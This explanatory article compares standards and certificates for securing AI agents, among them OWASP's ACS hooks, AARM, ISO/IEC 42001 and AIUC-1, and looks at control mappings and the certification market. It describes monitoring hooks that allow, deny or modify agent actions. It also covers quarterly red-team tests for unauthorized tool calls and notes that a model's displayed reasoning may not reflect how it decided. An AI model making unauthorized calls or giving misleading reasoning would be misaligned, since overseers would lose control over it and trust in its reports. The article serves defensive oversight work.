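According to the launch release, carried by CIO Influence, the agent's software triggers a "hook" whenever the agent receives input, calls a tool, stores a memory, runs code or starts a sub-agent. A policy check then returns "allow", "deny" or "modify" before the action goes ahead. OWASP's *Supported hooks*, which seems to document an earlier version under another name, includes sample messages. In one, an agent has read an email about a suspicious login and is about to text its user. The message includes the tool, the phone number, the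 proposed text, the model's reason for the tool call, and the agent and session. The policy check could change the text before it is sent.

| | AARM | ACS |
|---|---|---|
| **Main subject** | What a checking product must do | How agent software asks for a check and receives the answer |
| **Decisions** | Allow, deny, modify, ask a person, defer | Allow, deny, modify in the launch release |
| **Comparison with the user's request** | Required | Left to the policy |
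| **Records** | Signed receipts | Activity traces in existing logging formats |
| **Message format** | None yet | Defined |

One product could probably satisfy both ACS and AARM by receiving a message through an ACS hook, applying AARM's checks and sending back the verdict. AARM has no message format, as Errico acknowledges, and ACS supplies one.

The verdicts are a minor obstacle. If ACS has only three verdicts, the product can delay its answer while a person decides, and deny the action if nobody replies. This workaround may be unnecessary, because NHI Mgmt Group's analysis of version 0.1.0 lists five decisions that closely match AARM's. Coverage is a bigger problem. AARM requires the product to intercept every action, but a hook exists only where the agent's developer has built one. The roadmap in a copy of the project's introduction, *Agent Control Standard*, postpones until version 3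 the changes that would let MCP and A2A carry "deny" and "modify". Until then, a product might need its own gateway for some calls.

The standards' technical parts fit together better than the organizations' plans do. Resilient Cyber notes that the makers of several coding agents independently arrived at very similar hooks. This is good evidence that the basic design is sound, but it doesn't make their messages compatible. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated ACS, whose verdicts are allow, warn, deny and escalate. OWASP's launch version has no "warn", so a program that connects the two would have to decide whether a warning lets the action proceed. The Cloud Security Alliance is fitting AARM into its own ten-layer design for controlling agents, according to its *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane*.

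### What ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certify

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how a company manages AI. An accredited body certifies the company after checking that it sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. The standard came out almost a year before MCP and contains little on tools, delegation or prompt injection. Northfold could follow a careful process, decide that broad access to customers' files was an acceptable risk, and still be certified.

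ISO/IEC 27090 is closer to agent security, since it covers attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them. ISO's members voted on a draft in 2025. The standard is guidance, so it can inform an audit but can't be the basis for a certificate.

AIUC-1 is a certificate for agents themselves, published by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls, an annual audit and quarterly technical tests. One mandatory control, reproduced on myctrl.tools, requires outside experts to test at least every three months whether the agent makes unauthorized tool calls or opens restricted information.

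AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the international body that monitors the financial system, the Financial Stability Board, gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. The company shows how it restricts the agent to approved payment tools, limits transactions and records each call. A tester then tries to make the agent break those limits. The resulting report lists what the tester found, what the company fixed and which risks remain, and the bank decides whether to accept them. AIUC also warns that a model's displayed reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. OWASP's sample messages include that reasoning, so a program that checks these messages should give it little weight.

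Northfold could reasonably hold both certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 would show that it has a process for setting limits on its agent, and AIUC-1 would show that those limits worked when tested.

### Mapping one control across four texts

A NIST report from 2024, IR 8477, describes several ways to map standards to each other. The most exact borrows from set theory. Suppose Northfold has already met requirement A and a customer now asks about requirement B:

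| Relationship | Meaning | What Northfold still has to do for B |
|---|---|---|
| **A equals B** | Both ask for the same thing | Nothing |
| **A is a superset of B** | A includes all of B and more | Nothing |
| **A is a subset of B** | B includes all of A and more | The rest of B |
| **A intersects B** | They overlap, but each has something the other lacks | The part of B outside A |
| **No relationship** | They have nothing in common | All of B |

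The person doing the mapping must also state whether the comparison is based on wording, meaning or result, because two texts can use the same words for different things.

Limiting an agent's access to tools is a good test, since nearly everyone recommends it. The table starts from AC-06, the least-privilege control in NIST's SP 800-53. The classifications are judgments, and another reader might disagree with some.

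| Text | What it asks for | How AC-06 relates to it |
|---|---|---|
| **OSSASAI, TB-01** | Minimal access to files, commands, networks and connected services for an agent's tools | Superset |
| **AARM, R9** | Credentials and tool access limited to what each action needs | Intersects |
| **AIUC-1, D003** | Approved tools only, limits on calls or transactions, and a record of each call | Intersects |
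| **ISO/IEC 42001, A.9.4** | Use of the AI system as intended | Little or none |

In the first row, *Tool Blast Radius* (TB-01), from a small open standard for agents called OSSASAI, applies least privilege to tools. AC-06 also covers people and every other program, so if the bank has applied it properly to its agents, it has met TB-01. In the second row, AC-06 would let an agent keep the same narrow access for a whole session, but AARM recommends new limits for each action. In the third row, the bank would have to add records and limits on use.

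Published mappings are often less informative. Pillar Security's *Unrestricted API/Tool Invocation* links this risk to two AIUC-1 controls, three OWASP categories, two articles of the EU AI Act and "ISO: A.9.4, A.10.2", without explaining how any of them relate or naming the ISO standard. A.9.4 covered access control in the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, a general information security standard, but that edition has no A.10.2 and ISO/IEC 42001 does, so Pillar Security almost certainly means 42001. A hurried reader could still conclude that ISO/IEC 42001 requires limits on tool access.

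### Why chains of mappings fail

With six standards, a company would need 15 mappings to compare every pair directly. It is tempting to map each one to a central text and work out the rest, but this often gives wrong answers. Consider three requirements from the texts above, in simplified form:

- A, from AC-06: limit access.
- B, from AIUC-1: limit access to tools, limit the number of calls, and record each call.
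- C, from AARM: record each call and sign the record.

A intersects B because both limit access, and B intersects C because both require records, but A and C have nothing in common. If the bank followed the mappings from A to C, it might offer a list of its agents' permissions as evidence that it keeps signed records.

Some relationships can be safely inferred by chaining mappings. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C. Two requirements that each include all of a third must overlap at least on that third. But once "intersects" appears in the chain, someone usually has to compare the original texts, and the AC-06 table suggests this will happen often.

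Mappings also link one control to many. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* links SP 800-53's account management control to eleven controls in the matrix, and its access enforcement control to three. The mapping covers an edition with 243 controls, and the current edition has 247, so a company that uses the mapping has to check what changed.

Machine-readable formats help with that kind of upkeep. NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a format for storing control lists, overlays, security plans and audit results as structured files in which each control has an identifier. If the bank stores its evidence this way, a program can find every place where the bank relies on a changed control, and Northfold can give several customers the same evidence without retyping it.

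OSCAL can't show whether "minimal" access in one text means the same as "only what is needed" in another, or whether an auditor will accept evidence that someone else collected. A program would also process the mistaken link from AC-06 to signed records as if it were correct. AIUC thinks machine-readable evidence could make assessments easier to compare, but wants it to be optional for banks.

### How much the published texts overlap

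The most detailed figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance, which compared each of its 247 controls with five other texts. "No gap" means the other text fully covers the control, and "full gap" means it doesn't cover the control at all.

| Compared with the AI Controls Matrix | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AIC4, a German list for AI cloud services** | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) |
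| **ISO/IEC 42001** | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| **AIUC-1** | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
| **EU AI Act** | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
| **NIST's AI risk framework and its generative AI profile** | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

Of the 104 controls that AIUC-1 does not cover at all, 97 concern subjects such as building security and staff vetting, which AIUC-1 leaves by design to ISO 27001 and SOC 2, an American audit of service companies. AIUC-1 fully covers 47 percent of the other 150 controls in the matrix, partly covers 49 percent and misses 5 percent. A company with AIUC-1 and a general security certificate would therefore have a good start on meeting the matrix's controls.

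The 59 percent figure for ISO/IEC 42001 is harder to accept. Bregkou describes the standard as setting high-level objectives and the matrix as a way to put them into practice. A general duty to manage risk can seem to cover many specific safeguards without requiring any of them. If the graders counted such duties as full coverage, the figure is too high for a customer who wants to know which safeguards Northfold has built.

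The comparison also shows only how much of the matrix each text covers, not how much of each text the matrix covers, so the 85 percent for AIC4 doesn't mean that a company following the matrix has met 85 percent of AIC4. The alliance did the grading itself and runs a certification program based on the matrix, so an independent team might well reach different numbers.

The totals show little about how the other texts relate to each other. AIC4 and ISO/IEC 42001 must fully cover at least 108 of the same controls, because 210 + 145 − 247 = 108. ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 controls and AIUC-1 fully covers 70, which add up to less than 247, so their overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 70. A company that wants to reuse an ISO/IEC 42001 audit for AIUC-1 needs the control-by-control tables or, better, a direct comparison of the two.

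OWASP released its own mapping to established frameworks in September. Having two independent mappings could be useful because auditors can compare them and look closely at the controls where they differ.

### Are buyers, insurers and auditors choosing one certificate?

AIUC-1 has gained more support than one might expect for a startup's standard. Its early adopters include UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs, according to LRQA, an assurance firm partnered with AIUC. Sensiba gained provisional approval as an auditor, joining Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. In July the compliance software company Drata added AIUC-1 to its product. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) explains that purchases slow when buyers have trouble judging agents.

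Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell, audit or hold the certificate. It shows that suppliers expect demand, but it doesn't show that many buyers insist on AIUC-1. Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, thinks customer requests would be the clearest reason for a vendor to get it. The suppliers present AIUC-1 as an addition to ISO/IEC 42001, not a replacement. Sensiba suggests pursuing the two in parallel, and Intercom calls AIUC-1 a complement.

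Insurance might make AIUC-1 harder to avoid. AIUC's Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often enforce the steps a company must take to get certified. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, ElevenLabs said its certificate let "leading insurers" cover AI-specific risks for the first time. The card brands behind PCI DSS used similar pressure, and a shop that refused their terms couldn't take cards. Northfold, however, can sell an agent without this insurance unless the bank demands it.

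AIUC also has a conflict of interest. It writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents failed. This gives AIUC a real incentive to be strict, which the rating agencies lacked. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss falls on AIUC rather than on other insurers.

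### Competition and the cost of another audit

There is a good case for letting several standards compete for now. Nobody has shown which controls best prevent attacks on agents, and a single early standard could commit everyone to the wrong ones. AIUC-1 had a new edition for the second quarter of 2026, while ISO standards usually take years to revise. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked rules for agents' permissions third among the most important security priorities and methods for auditing AI systems seventh. If experts still want both developed, it is early to choose one standard. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells AI security audits, although the paper was independently reviewed.

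Competition between standards is less useful where they already agree. Three auditors who each ask Northfold for proof that its agent can open only approved tools will all learn the same thing. If three certificates each required quarterly tests, Northfold would undergo 12 rounds a year on one agent and would probably have to delay some of its monthly updates. A large competitor could spread the cost of testing over many more customers.

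Competition can also lower standards. AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools. The vendor also chooses its own auditor. Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC 2. If the bank accepts any of several certificates, Northfold has a reason to get the cheapest, and auditors who want its business have a reason to be lenient.

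Choosing one standard wouldn't solve this, because SOC 2 faces the same pressure despite having little direct competition. The bank can ask which tools, data and model version the auditor examined, and request the latest quarterly test. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that an agent should be reassessed after a change to its model, tools or permissions. Northfold's agent could go through several such changes before its next annual audit.
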